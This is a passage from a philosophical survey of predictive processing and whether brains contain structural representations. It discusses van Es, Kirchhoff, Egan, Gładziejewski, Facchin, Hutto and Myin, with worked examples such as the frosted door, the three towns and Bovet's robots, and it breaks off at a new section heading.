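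This account also covers errors. A street artist can paint a pavement so that it seems to have a hole in it when seen from one spot. The painting produces the pattern of light that edges usually produce, so the viewer's visual system responds as it would to edges. When the viewer walks round the painting or touches the ground, the new patterns no longer match those a hole would produce. Van Es and Myin describe this as misperception without misrepresentation.

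Orlandi still posits representations to explain how we see a partly hidden cup as a whole cup and a cow as a cow. Van Es and Myin reply that the visual system only ever learned from partial views of cups, so it is no surprise that a partial view triggers the usual response. They regard classifying an animal as a cow as part of a linguistic practice. This may be right about the word "cow", but a sheepdog herds an unfamiliar sheep like any other. Van Es and Myin would have to treat this as another trained response that extends to similar cases. That is plausible, because trained networks do respond appropriately to new examples, but it puts most of the explanation in the present wiring and leaves the history to explain how that wiring came about.

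### Van Es's charge of inconsistency

In another chapter, van Es argues that predictive processing contradicts itself on Hohwy's reading. Hohwy gives every predicting system a boundary like the one that secludes the brain, so that the system must infer and represent only what lies outside that boundary. He identifies the boundary with a Markov blanket, a set of states that statistically separates a system from its surroundings. Once we know those states, learning about the inside adds nothing to what we know about the outside. For the whole brain, the blanket consists of its sensory input and its outputs to the body.

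Each level of the brain's hierarchy predicts the one below, so each has its own boundary. Suppose A is the top level and B is the next one down. A must represent B because B lies outside A's boundary. But A and B together also form a system, which doesn't have to represent B because B is inside it. Van Es concludes that the theory both requires and does not require a representation of B.

Van Es considers three replies. The first is that the relevant boundary depends on what we are studying, but then a system's need for representations would change with our interests. The second is that only one boundary matters, such as the outermost, but theorists now draw Markov blankets around whole societies too, and he sees no principled reason to privilege one of them. The third is to accept whatever the mathematics implies. He answers that it implies only that a scientist who knew A's states could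 draw conclusions about B's, since the same formalism applies to a pebble, which draws no conclusions.

A better reply than these is that the two requirements apply to different systems. A hospital pharmacy needs written orders from the wards because the pharmacists can't see the patients. The hospital as a whole doesn't need to send itself orders about its own wards. Van Es would get a contradiction only by assuming that the parts of a system never need anything the whole doesn't need, and the pharmacy is a counterexample.

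His argument is still a problem for Hohwy, who wants the boundary to separate a mind from its world. If every level has such a boundary, one brain contains many overlapping agents. Hohwy admits this and suggests ranking the agents by how well they keep prediction error low in the long run, which he expects to favour the nervous system as a whole.

Van Es proposes that "infer" should mean only that one system reliably covaries with another. A can covary with B while A and B together covary with a third level, so inference at more than one level poses no puzzle. A drawback is that, in this sense, a tree infers its age by growing rings. He accepts that the models and inferences belong to the scientists. On this instrumentalist view, the mathematics is a tool for describing how organisms relate to their surroundings, and the organisms themselves don't use it.

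### Fictions and idealisations

Some philosophers, known as fictionalists about neural representation, think that scientists can't do without talk of representation, but deny that this shows brains represent anything. They borrow from Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. A child with a bubble machine might pretend that each bubble is a spaceship that escapes if it crosses the garden fence. There are no spaceships, but the child can still count the escapes correctly, because the count depends on real bubbles. A neuroscientist who describes predictions passing down the cortex and errors passing up is likewise tracking real electrical and chemical changes.

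Fictionalists point out that this vocabulary tends to disappear as the descriptions become more detailed. Theorists first write that the brain estimates how precise its errors are. When they describe the mechanism, they write about receptors that make certain cells more excitable, and nothing seems to be left for "estimate" to describe. This is weak evidence, because a full description of a calculator's transistors leaves out addition too, and few people conclude that calculators don't add. If the predictions in the model are a useful pretence, as fictionalists hold, nobody needs to search for a neural counterpart of each one. Clark, by contrast, has said that without the right neural implementation predictive processing would fail as a distinctive empirical theory.

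Kirchhoff has moved towards a similar position since his paper with Robertson. In *The Idealized Mind*, Kirchhoff (2025) compares neural representations to the frictionless planes of physics and the infinite populations of biology. He holds that nothing in reality corresponds to these idealisations, but that a science can use them and still aim at the truth. He therefore rejects the inference that we should be instrumentalists about a model because it is idealised, which he calls the literalist fallacy.

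Kirchhoff's clearest example is the spike train, which many neuroscientists regard as the signal one neuron sends to another. He describes an experimenter who presents the same stimulus repeatedly, counts a neuron's spikes in each of ten short intervals and averages the counts over the trials. No neuron receives this average, he argues, so the only receivers of the spike train are the scientists. This is a good objection to treating the average as a message. But neuroscientists also use "spike train" for the spikes on a single trial, and these do affect the next cell. The example therefore doesn't show that neurons send each other nothing that could carry content.

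Arguing from idealisation faces a more general difficulty, because a thing can exist even if our model of it is idealised. Maley, in *Comments on The Idealized Mind*, mentions the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which model the voltage across a nerve fibre's membrane. They treat the voltage as changing continuously, although it depends on the movement of separate ions. Physiologists still measure real voltages. Kirchhoff therefore needs some other reason to think that neural representations don't exist. Maley also worries that on Kirchhoff's view no physical system computes anything. In his *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, Kirchhoff answers that an engineered computer can compute a function to any chosen finite precision, but that we have no evidence that nervous systems do so.

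In *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, Drayson objects to Kirchhoff's claim that idealisations are neither true nor false. If the statement that a neuron represents an edge has no truth conditions, she doesn't see how anyone could understand it, let alone learn from it. Fictionalists avoid this problem because they can say that the statement is literally false and that we therefore look for another point in it.

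Kirchhoff argues in his *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson* that only the idealised parts of a model lack truth values. Population geneticists, for example, assume an infinite population to remove the effects of chance. If gene frequencies then differ from the model's predictions, something such as natural selection must be responsible. Kirchhoff compares the assumption to a hammer, which is useful without being true or false, and says that scientists give it meaning by using it.

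This works for the infinite population, which has a definite mathematical role. The role of "represents" in a model of a neuron is less clear if claims that use it are neither true nor false. Kirchhoff also says that the claim that spike trains transmit information is false if taken literally. A claim that can be false has truth conditions, so on this point he is closer to the fictionalists than he wants to be.

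### A model that the organism enacts

Ramstead and colleagues reject less of representational predictive processing than any of these critics do. They accept that an organism's internal states encode a recognition density, but deny that the brain encodes a generative model. On their account, the model exists only in the organism's behaviour, which they say "entails" it.

They base this on active inference, in which an organism selects courses of action that it expects to keep its free energy low. Suppose a woman is cold. Her generative model includes an expectation of being warm, because warmth is normal for creatures like her, so she puts on a coat. The model links cold, coats and warmth, and these links span her body, her actions and her wardrobe. She makes the expectation true by acting on it, so it doesn't report an existing fact. Ramstead and colleagues similarly say that when an organism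 moves its hand, nothing in the world corresponds to the movement until the organism produces it.

They conclude that the generative model is a control system and can't be a structural representation. But they also say that the internal states encode "exploitable structural similarities", which the organism uses to control its actions. So their disagreement with Kiefer and Hohwy is about which item resembles the world. They also say that the internal states encode beliefs about the environment, but in Bayesian statistics a belief is only a probability distribution, so this doesn't settle whether the states can be false.

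The updating also needs explaining. When the large shape appeared at the frosted door, the woman's brain needed the generative model to revise its probabilities. Ramstead and colleagues would say that the model determines the direction in which her internal states change but is not one of them. Something physical still has to make them change in that direction. If it is the strength of the connections between her neurons, Kiefer and Hohwy could reasonably say that the connections encode the model, and the dispute would then be largely about the word "encode".

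### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan's view lies between these positions and the claim that brains literally have contentful states. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, she describes it as realism about vehicles combined with pragmatism about content. The neural structures that take part in a computation are real, and so are their causal relations to things like edges. The statement that a structure represents an edge is a gloss on the theory rather than part of it, and scientists add it partly because of what they want to explain.

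Egan's critics Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies argue that neuroscientists can't identify a vehicle without first giving it a content. Egan agrees that content often comes first. A researcher may begin by supposing that certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges, find out exactly what the cells respond to, and then revise the description. Egan regards the first description as a placeholder that helped the research. She also thinks a theory should still apply in environments where its usual gloss would not.

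Egan's distinction between a theory and its gloss suits predictive processing well. In the frosted-door example, she can say that the arithmetic belongs to the theory and "cat" belongs to the gloss. Wiese uses her distinction to separate mathematical content from cognitive content.

Radical enactivists can accept most of this, since on Egan's view the talk of cats comes from scientists, who have language. They would object to what remains, because if a certain firing rate stands for the number 0.3, we can still ask what makes it stand for 0.3 and not 0.4. Egan could answer that the number is also part of the scientists' description, but that would bring her view closer to van Es's. The two would still disagree about computation, because Egan thinks the brain really does what the mathematics describes.

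### What would tell the positions apart

All these theorists can agree on the recordings from the woman's brain and on what she does at the door. They differ more over what research should look for.

| Position | What it keeps | What it gives up | What it would change in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutto | Learning from error, and contentless expectations | Neural hypotheses about the world | Explanations of animals without language should not need content |
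| van Es and Myin | Wiring that experience has tuned | Inner models that the brain consults | The history of exposure should explain what a creature responds to |
| Fictionalism | Talk of representation, as pretence | Neural representations | No need to find a neural counterpart for each prediction |
| Kirchhoff | Idealised models, as scientists' tools | Neural representation and computation | Success in modelling a brain would not show that the brain computes |
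| Ramstead and colleagues | A recognition density that internal states encode | A generative model that the brain encodes | Studies of the model should include action and surroundings |
| Egan | Vehicles and computation | Content as part of the theory | The same theory should hold where its usual gloss does not |

Daniel Williams defends inner models against views of this kind in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*. He argues that a brain could not predict its input as well as it does unless it had a model of whatever produces that input.

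The frosted door shows what he has in mind. Suppose one brain has learned only that a large shape is a cat with probability 0.3. Another has separate settings for how common each animal is and for what shape each one makes. Under the usual conditions, both give the same answer. Then suppose the dog is probably at the vet, which raises the probability of a cat behind the door, before any shape appears, from 0.6 to 0.95. When a large shape appears, the second brain weighs 0.95 × 0.2 for a cat against 0.05 × 0.7 for a dog, and gives a probability of about 0.84 for a cat. The first brain still gives 0.3, and would need many more visits to the door to correct itself.

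An experiment could therefore distinguish a brain with a model of the source from one that has only learned a response to each shape. If people adjust at once, as they probably do in cases like this, an account that mentions only past exposure is incomplete. Van Es and Myin would have to add that experience produced wiring with separate parts for animals and shapes, and fictionalists would have to allow that some parts of the model have neural counterparts. But Hutto could accept the result as easily as Williams. A brain with that wiring would reach 0.84 whether or not any of its parts could be true or false, so Williams also needs a reason to think a match between the brain's structure and the world's can be accurate as well as useful.

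## What structural resemblance is and whether predictive models have it

Kiefer and Hohwy hold that a generative model represents the world because relations among its parts match relations among things in the world. Hutto and Myin reply that such matches are common in nature. Both claims depend on what counts as a match, which philosophers have defined fairly exactly.

### Matching relations

A street map is flat and made of paper, and it looks very little like a city. It is useful because relations on the map match relations in the city. If the dot for the station lies nearer to the dot for the museum than to the dot for the harbour, then the station itself is nearer to the museum than to the harbour. The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, takes over a definition of this kind of match from Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. Suppose we have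 a set of items V with relations among them, and a target set O with relations among its own members. V structurally resembles O if

1. at least some items in V pair off one-to-one with items in O,
2. at least some relations among items in V pair off one-to-one with relations among items in O, and
3. whenever one of these relations holds among items in V, its partner holds among the corresponding items in O.

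On the street map, dots pair with buildings, and "nearer on the paper" pairs with "nearer on the ground". The paired relations can be of different kinds, as when "darker blue than" on a sea chart pairs with "deeper than" in the sea. The definition requires only some items and some relations to pair up, so a map that leaves out every tree and lamp post still resembles the city.

Covariance holds over many occasions, but a structural resemblance can hold between two things that never change, such as a plan carved in stone and the temple it shows, and it can hold by accident. It also requires a set of related parts, which a single indicator lacks. A cell that fires when a cat is in view either fires or doesn't, and nothing within that one response matches the relation between the cat and the desk it is sitting on. Miłkowski and Gładziejewski argued in 2017 that representations based on structural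 resemblance differ from detectors.

Critics answer that indicators have structure too. The order of a thermometer's possible readings matches the order of temperatures. Even the infrared sensor on a garage door, which has only two states, switches on and off in a sequence that matches things coming and going in front of it. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, accepts that these are structural resemblances but withdraws his earlier claim that they make indicators a kind of map. A map has all its dots at once, whereas a thermometer shows only one reading at a time. The thermometer's whole range of readings matches the temperatures, but no single reading has the structure of its target.

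### Three towns

Suppose a system has three units with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which stand for towns A, B and C. The towns lie along a straight road at 0, 10 and 30 kilometres. The activations resemble the towns because the differences between them are proportional to the distances, with 0.1 of activation for every 10 kilometres. The system has to pick the town nearer to B. It subtracts the activations and gets a difference of 0.1 between A and B and 0.2 between B and C, so it picks A. This is correct, since A is 10 kilometres from B and C is 20.

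If C's activation changes to 0.25 while the towns stay where they are, the gap between B and C shrinks to 0.05, so the system wrongly picks C. The activations still resemble the towns in one respect, because their order from smallest to largest matches the order of the towns along the road. But the system compares gaps, not order, and the smaller gap no longer corresponds to the shorter distance. If C's activation had changed to 0.35 instead, the gap would have been 0.15, and the system would still have picked A. It succeeds as long as the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B, even if the gaps don't match the distances exactly.

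We have explained the system's success by a match between its inner structure and the road, and its failure by a mismatch, without assuming that any activation has content. This looks promising for a naturalist, but the same three numbers also match many other things.

| Unit | Activation | Town's position | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 km | 1 May |
| B | 0.2 | 10 km | 11 May |
| C | 0.4 | 30 km | 31 May |

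The activations fit the dates exactly as well as they fit the towns, with activation changing by 0.1 for every ten days. They also fit three towns at 0, 100 and 300 kilometres, and three weights of 1, 2 and 4 kilograms, so the numbers alone give us no reason to favour the original towns.

### Newman's problem

Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the physical world but not what has that structure. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected that if we know only that there are relations with a certain structure, we know almost nothing, because any collection with enough members has relations with that structure.

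We can illustrate Newman's objection, which Russell conceded, with the three activations 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and the relation "smaller than". We can pair 0.1 with a teapot, 0.2 with a bicycle and 0.4 with a cloud, and define a relation R that holds from the teapot to the bicycle, from the bicycle to the cloud, from the teapot to the cloud, and between nothing else. One activation is then smaller than another exactly when R holds between the paired objects, so the activations structurally resemble the three objects. R is a legitimate relation because in mathematics a relation is just a set of pairs, and we could define one like it for any three things. So if we claim only that the activations match a target under some relation, we claim only that the target has at least three members.

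We could rule out R by allowing only natural relations, such as distance or weight. That excludes the teapot as a target, but not the dates or the weights, because being ten days earlier is as natural a relation as being ten kilometres away. A theory that bases content on resemblance therefore needs something besides resemblance to select the target.

### Exploited resemblance

The standard fix is to count only the resemblances that a system exploits. The philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of exploitation is the most widely used, and Facchin's *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism* presents it as two tests. First, the system's later processing must be systematically sensitive to the relations among the internal items. Second, the items and relations in the target must matter to the system's tasks. For Shea, a system's tasks are the outputs it produces across a range of conditions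 and is supposed to produce because of natural selection, its own learning, or a designer's intentions.

The three-town system passes the test of sensitivity because it subtracts one activation from another. If the units were also arranged in a row on a circuit board, the system would not use that further relation among them. Whether it passes the test of relevance depends on its history. Suppose it guides a delivery van and learned to compare gaps through trials in which the van kept whatever settings got it from B to the nearer town. Then its learning depended on the distances between towns, not on dates. The teapot and the bicycle are ruled out for the same reason. A system with identical activations could instead have learned to choose between appointments, and then the dates would be its target.

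Exploitation also answers the objection that resemblance always runs in both directions, whereas representation need not. The van uses the activations to find its way among the towns. The towns also resemble the activations, but they don't represent them, because nothing uses the towns as a guide to the activations.

The drawback of this repair is that it brings back the function that teleosemanticists rely on, along with some of the indeterminacy. If the road is equally good throughout, the gaps match driving times and fuel as well as kilometres, and all three mattered to the van's learning. That learning could separate distance from driving time only if the van met roads where the nearer town took longer to reach. Still, choosing between distance and driving time is a much smaller problem than choosing between towns and teapots. Whether an exploited resemblance can also be accurate or inaccurate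 is a further question.

### Generative models as maps

Gładziejewski doubts that exploiting a structural resemblance is enough even to make something a representation. A key works only if its shape matches the lock, but nobody thinks the key represents the lock. He therefore borrows a challenge from the philosopher William Ramsey, who asks anyone positing a representation to show that it functions as one. Ramsey thinks many supposed representations fail this test. A fuel gauge informs a driver about the tank, but a cell in a frog's eye that responds to bugs is merely a causal step between the bug and the snap of the tongue.

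Gładziejewski's approach is to take a clear case of representation, the ordinary map, describe what it does for its users, and ask whether generative models do the same. He finds four features:

1. A map structurally resembles its target, and its usefulness depends on that resemblance.
2. It guides its user's actions.
3. It can do so while detached from the target, as when someone in Europe plans a walk through Tokyo.
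4. It lets its user detect errors, because someone who follows a bad map keeps failing to arrive.

Gładziejewski adds in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations* (2015) that these conditions are not a definition. Something that meets all four is similar enough to clear cases of representation to count as one, but other things might count too.

According to Gładziejewski, a generative model resembles the world in three respects, illustrated here by the woman at the frosted door. Her model's likelihoods, which make a large shape more probable given a dog than given a cat, should match how often the two animals produce large shapes. Its prior probabilities should match how common cats and dogs are at her door. Its dynamics, the way its variables affect one another over time, should match how things affect one another in the world. If a dog usually runs to the door when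 its owner picks up the lead, the variable for the dog should change correspondingly when the variable for the owner does.

The model also guides action. In Gładziejewski's example, someone mistakes a tiger for a plush toy and tries to hug it. The hug will produce large prediction errors, whereas the right hypothesis would have led to a safer action with fewer surprises. A bad hypothesis may keep error low on one occasion, but Gładziejewski expects it to lead to more error over many.

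On detachment, Gładziejewski compares the generative model to satellite navigation. A driver turns because of what the screen shows, often before seeing the junction, but keeps checking the screen against the road. Gładziejewski thinks generative models work this way in perception. It is less certain whether they can work with no current input, but he mentions theories on which dreams are simulations that the model runs while the senses have little influence.

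The fourth condition, error detection, is the most interesting because the brain can't compare its model with the world directly. Gładziejewski answers that map users can't either, but they notice when they keep bumping into things. The brain's counterpart is prediction error, a fallible sign that something is wrong, though it doesn't show what. A walker lost in New York may have a bad map, or she may have a good map and think she is in Upper Manhattan when she is in Brooklyn. Gładziejewski thinks predictive processing can mark this difference. The brain treats the error as a mistake about where it is on the map when it revises its current hypothesis, and as a fault in the map itself when it changes the model's parameters.

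A critic might say that structural resemblance is just covariance, since reducing prediction error tends to make brain states covary with their causes. Gładziejewski accepts the covariance but argues that resemblance explains it. A simple detector covaries with flies because flies set it off. In predictive processing, the brain generates its own expected signal, and the incoming signal only corrects it. The brain's expectations are good because its model's structure matches the world's. This reply is strong if brains have such models. But a brain that had merely learned a response to each shape at the frosted door would also covary with the animals, and resemblance would not explain that covariance.

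Predicting the input well is evidence that a model has the right structure, but it doesn't guarantee it. The model with only one kind of animal got the proportion of large shapes right too. This counts against a reviewer's suggestion, which Gładziejewski also mentions, that the resemblance follows from the mathematics. On this suggestion, minimising prediction error selects the model with the most evidence in its favour, so the model's structure must come to match the world's.

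### Facchin's challenge

Facchin, in *Are generative models structural representations?*, objects that nobody has shown that generative models resemble anything in the required way. He thinks that only Gładziejewski has argued for this and that later accounts assume his argument succeeds. As Facchin reconstructs it, the argument starts from the fact that we can write a generative model as a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow for each dependence. For the frosted door, the network would have a node for the animal, a node for the shape and an arrow between them. Such diagrams resemble their targets, since each node corresponds to one thing in the world and each arrow to one relation.

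Facchin objects that a Bayesian network is a mathematical object, whereas a vehicle has to be physical. A mathematical object cannot make a neuron fire, so the brain cannot exploit a resemblance that holds only between the network and the world. If the resemblance holds between something physical in the brain and the world, the account has to identify that physical thing. Gładziejewski wrote of a network that the brain implements, and left the neural details to other research. Those details matter because a mathematical description can have structure that the thing described lacks. For example, an equation describing a falling stone can have several terms without the stone having a part for each term.

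Facchin then considers other ways to fill the gap, including diagrams by neuroscientists that map the computations of predictive processing onto layers of the cortex. These diagrams describe how signals physically pass between groups of neurons. But they have no nodes for cats or doors, so a brain that matches them does not thereby match anything outside itself.

Artificial neural networks are both mathematical graphs and rough models of brains, but the strengths of their connections, or weights, normally lack the one-to-one pairing that structural resemblance needs. Much of what a trained network has learned is in its weights, and each weight contributes to many things. A network that first learns to recognise cats and then dogs adjusts the same weights until they work for both, so no particular weight is only for cats. Facchin also rejects relaxing the definition so that one item can pair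 with several targets. If an item pairs with both a cat and a dog, he argues, it is wrong only when neither is there, and so it represents "cat or dog".

This part of the argument is weaker than it seems, because sharing a vehicle does not by itself make its content disjunctive. Suppose that the van's computer uses the activations 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 to choose between towns during the day and between appointments in the evening, and that it learned each task separately. The same three activations then pair with two targets, but the computer is not representing "towns or appointments" at noon, because the current task selects the pairing. Weights might work similarly, with the current pattern of activity determining which of their many uses applies. Someone would still have to show that real networks work this way.

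Friston suggests that the anatomy of the whole brain mirrors the world. The visual areas that process an object's identity are partly separate from those that process its position, much as what an object is depends little on where it is. Facchin accepts that this is a real resemblance, but the representation would then be the whole brain and its target the whole world, which doesn't help explain why someone mistakes a pile of clothes for a burglar. Such a representation would also fail Gładziejewski's detachment condition, because a living brain is always in causal contact with the world.

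Kiefer and Hohwy do better, because they take the items to be patterns of activity and the relations to be the causal links between them. Facchin mainly objects that they make the content of each part depend on its role within the network. If the part for "dog" gets its content from its links with the parts for barks and farms, it would have that content whether or not the network resembled anything, so the resemblance doesn't explain the content. Kiefer and Hohwy can reply that the right roles come with a resemblance. Facchin answers that covariance also comes with resemblances, as in the thermometer, and nobody concludes that covariance theories are really resemblance theories.

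Another argument is that if a Bayesian network is useful because it resembles its target, then whatever runs it must resemble the target too. Facchin replies that an ordinary computer can run a generative model on arbitrary symbols. This reply is less convincing, because a computer's symbols can take part in a structural resemblance through the way the machine processes them. The strings of digits for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 don't differ in size, but the subtracting circuit processes them as if they did, and O'Brien and Opie allow causal and inferential relations to count. The strings stand in the relation "gives a larger result when subtracted", and that relation matches distance. We could not find this resemblance by looking at the symbols alone.

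Facchin concludes that the claim that generative models are structural representations is unjustified at present, but he does not say it is false.

### A predictive robot

Facchin goes further in his study of robots built by the engineer Simon Bovet. Each robot has a separate set of artificial neurons for each sense and for its motors. Within each set, one group of neurons registers the current state of the sensor or motor, and another holds the state that the rest of the network predicts. The difference between them is the prediction error, which passes to the other sets. The connections between sets start untrained and grow stronger when the neurons they join fire together. For example, the camera image expands when the robot drives forward, so the network learns to expect each when the other occurs. The predicted motor state drives the motors, so the robot moves in ways that make its predictions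 true.

One of Bovet's experiments copied the behaviour of female crickets, which turn towards a male's song. Turning makes the visual scene sweep past, which triggers a reflex that turns the cricket back. To reach the male, she has to predict the sweep her turning causes and so suppress the reflex. Bovet's robot had a light in place of the song, and its battery level rose whenever it reached the light. When Bovet raised the network's predicted battery level, the robot set off towards the light, because the network had learned to predict a higher level there. He also added noise that made the robot swerve. When he removed the connections between vision and the motors, the robot zigzagged and often failed to reach the light. With the connections in place, it predicted the visual effects of its swerves and went to the light smoothly.

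This small predictive processing system has a generative model, so it is a fair place to look for representational vehicles. Facchin takes his conditions for a vehicle from the representationalists. A vehicle must have a definite content about something in the world, rather than about the state of the system's own sensors, and it must have that content because of an exploited resemblance. It must also fit the mathematical description of the system.

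Facchin finds that the patterns of activity fail Shea's test, which requires the target of a resemblance to matter to the system's tasks. The patterns surely resemble something in the surroundings, because resemblance is easy to find. But Bovet described what each group of neurons is supposed to do entirely in terms of sensors and motors, such as matching the brightness of a pixel in the camera image, and he said that his robots had no particular task. Facchin argues that learning doesn't give them one either, because strengthening connections between neurons that fire together does not select anything for its effects. So the only targets that could matter are states of the robot's own sensors and motors. The connections fail for the same reason, and also because each weight serves many purposes at once.

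Facchin responds to the objection that the robot is too simple to teach us much about brains by arguing that it can do more than react to what is in front of it. In another experiment, the robot learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze, where a touch on its sensors at the start indicated which way to turn. It learned to expect a certain shift in its camera image after the touch, and it reached the reward by turning to produce that shift.

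The main difficulty, more than simplicity, is that Facchin's verdict on the patterns of activity depends on Bovet having given his robots no purpose in the world. Suppose a company built an identical robot to find lights. By Shea's test, this robot would have a task that concerns lights, and its inner patterns might exploit a resemblance to its surroundings. Real crickets are more like the company's robot, because natural selection favoured circuits that got females to males.

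Facchin anticipates this and argues that predictive systems in nature also lack tasks that concern the world. Theorists say these systems only have to minimise prediction error. They also describe perceptual illusions as optimal results, which makes little sense if the system's task is to perceive the world accurately. Neither point is decisive. Heart valves respond only to the pressure on either side of them, but their function is to keep blood moving in one direction. Similarly, a brain might do its job in the world by reducing its own prediction error. An illusion can also be the best result a mechanism could reach from its input and still be a failure at what the mechanism is for, like a frog's snap at an air-gun pellet.

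So the robot shows that a system can predict its input and act on its predictions without containing any vehicles by these standards. That refutes the view that being a generative model is enough to be a representation, but it is much weaker evidence about animals.

### Replies and alternatives

In his paper on maps and simulations, Facchin distinguishes a map, which is one structured item, from a simulation, in which a series of states changes as the target changes. For example, a shop's computer might track stock by subtracting each sale from the previous count. The sequence of counts matches the sequence of stock levels, though no single count has the structure of the stockroom. Facchin suggests that representationalists about predictive processing should claim that the brain contains simulations, since map-like items are so hard to find there, but he doesn't adopt this position himself.

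This would ease the problem with weights. In a simulation, the weights only have to move the network from one pattern of activity to the next in a way that matches what happens outside, as when the pattern for an owner with a lead gives way to the pattern for a dog at the door. Individual weights don't have to correspond to anything. But the representation is now the process itself, so we can't say that the brain computes with structural representations as a walker consults a map. Facchin also notes that philosophers disagree about whether simulation explains why something is a representation at all, or only what it represents once we know it is one.

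Pain and Mann combine resemblance with teleosemantics, starting from Gładziejewski's account of models. They apply it to a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. The rat's model gives the probability that the lever will produce certain sights and feelings, links pressing the lever to food, and includes how often the rat meets real levers as opposed to dummies. They treat the signals between levels of the model as messages in Millikan's sense. A higher level sends a prediction, and the level below adjusts its expectations accordingly. This helps the rat only if the prediction stands in the right relation to the lever, and that relation gives the prediction its content.

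One objection to the scheme is that a messenger normally has better access to its subject than its audience does, but the higher levels are further from the world. Pain and Mann compare a higher level to an analyst who never leaves the house but gets letters from many forgetful servants. The analyst can put together what no one servant knows or remembers, and send news back to each of them. Another objection is that a prediction error seems to be about a prediction, so it can't be what gives a model its content. Pain and Mann agree, and say that error signals keep a model accurate, while its content comes from resemblance, perhaps beginning with a rough structure that the brain has from birth.

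Pain and Mann also need to connect the function of reducing prediction error with the function of representing the world accurately. They argue that reducing error maximises the mutual information between a model and the world, and that this amounts to accurate representation. The brain with crossed wiring at the frosted door is a counterexample to the second claim, since its mutual information was as high as the normal brain's but its answers were systematically wrong. Pain and Mann could drop that claim. The rat's learning preserved its model because the model got the lever pressed, which directly gives the model a function in the world.

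Their account doesn't meet Facchin's demand for a physical item that resembles the world, because the models still depend on such an item. Even if Facchin is right about models, though, the signals between levels might still get content from their function. Predictive processing would then involve representations, though not the ones that Gładziejewski and most other representationalists have in mind.

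Gładziejewski has since made some concessions. His 2015 paper concluded that brains are thoroughly representational to the extent that they use generative models to reduce uncertainty. In *Predictive processing, implicit and explicit*, he argues that theorists have used "predictive processing" for two sorts of mechanism. Some contain an explicit model, whose variables are separate physical parts with content that depends on their place in the whole. Others only have processing biases that fit the statistics of natural scenes. For example, a visual system might "predict" common patterns of edges in the sense that it passes signals forward in a way that suits them, though no part of it stands for a cause that the system has to identify. He thinks talk of representation is a mere gloss on mechanisms of this second sort, so he accepts much of what Orlandi says about them.

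An explicit model need not contain explicit rules. On his view, a brain may have separate parts for cats and dogs but none for Bayes' rule, as long as its parts change roughly as the rule requires.

The division is useful because it turns a dispute about the whole theory into smaller questions about particular mechanisms. In the frosted-door example, the brain with separate settings has an explicit model in Gładziejewski's sense, while the brain with only a learned response to each shape has a bias. An experiment that distinguished the two brains would be evidence for separable parts, but it would not show where those parts are in the brain, which is what Facchin wants to know.

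## Whether using a resemblance gives a model correctness conditions

Suppose neuroscientists found what Facchin asks for, a physical structure in the woman's brain with separate parts for cats, dogs and shapes, whose relations match those at her frosted door. Suppose also that her brain uses this match whenever she decides whether to open the door. Gładziejewski, Kiefer and Hohwy would say that the structure is accurate when it matches what is behind the door and inaccurate when it doesn't. In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin allow, at least for the sake of argument, that brains contain and use structures of this kind, but deny that the structures have correctness conditions. They argue that standing in for something isn't enough for content, and that content would explain nothing that the resemblance and its use don't already explain.

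### Standing in for something without describing it

Hutto and Myin use a delegate as an example of a stand-in without content. Suppose an ambassador can't attend a dinner and sends a colleague in her place. He may only be able to do her job if he resembles her in certain respects, such as height or "capacity for witty repartee". He is her representative, but he doesn't describe her. If he is less witty than she is, the dinner may go badly, but nothing about him is false. Hutto and Myin think the same is true of an inner state that stands in for something outside.

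The example leaves out how maps are used. A walker uses a map to deal with the city, but the dinner guests don't use the colleague to deal with the ambassador. Suppose a tailor measures the colleague to cut a suit for the ambassador. If the colleague's arms are three centimetres shorter than the ambassador's, the sleeves will be too short. Even then, we would say that the tailor was wrong about the ambassador's arms, not that the colleague's arms were wrong. So the changed example still favours Hutto and Myin, but only because it includes a tailor who can make judgements. Nothing in the woman's brain makes judgements as the tailor does, so any mistake in it has to belong to the structure itself.

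Segundo-Ortin and Hutto generalize the argument in *Similarity-Based Cognition* (2019). On their reconstruction, their opponents reason that a structure can match its target more or less closely, so it can be more or less accurate, and that whatever can be accurate has content. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto see no reason to accept the step from closeness to accuracy. Two sisters may look more or less alike, for instance, but neither is an accurate or inaccurate account of the other. They add that people can work out the moon's position from the tide, as a forester can work out a tree's age from its rings, even though the tide is neither true nor false.

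Defenders of structural representation mostly accept that resemblance alone isn't enough for content. They claim that a resemblance has content when a system exploits it. The tide example doesn't settle whether they are right, because the person who exploits the tide can already make statements.

### Whether content would be superfluous

Hutto and Myin's second argument arose from a dispute about imagination. In experiments that Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published in 1971, people judged whether two shapes were the same, apparently by imagining one turning until it matched the other or clearly didn't. Lucia Foglia and Rick Grush argued that the best explanation involves a mental image that really rotates, and that such an image is a model of the shape and therefore represents it.

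Hutto and Myin grant that people may use a model here but deny that it must represent anything. On their account, a person's success depends on the model corresponding to the shape and on her using it appropriately because it does. Neither she nor any part of her needs to "take" the correspondence to hold. Hutto and Myin see no compelling reason to think that also giving the model correctness conditions would help explain her success. François Tonneau had drawn the same conclusion in a 2011 review of Ramsey's book, where he wrote that "what does the explanatory job is the notion of isomorphism" (the match in structure), not the notion of representation.

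Either this argument or the argument from the delegate could succeed even if the other failed. The argument from the delegate shows at most that a stand-in needs something more to have content. If content explains nothing, there is no reason to look for that further requirement.

Hutto and Myin hold that the correctness conditions of human imagination belong to a judgement, which depends on language, and not to the image. Facchin, in *Is radically enactive imagination really contentless?*, recounts their example of a person who pictures a big silver arch. If she is judging what the Arc de Triomphe looks like, she is wrong, because it isn't silver. If she is judging what it would look like in silver, she can be right with the same image. The example shows that an image doesn't fix its own correctness conditions, but not that only language can fix them. In the rotation task, the need to match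 one particular shape might fix them without any words.

### Correcting a model

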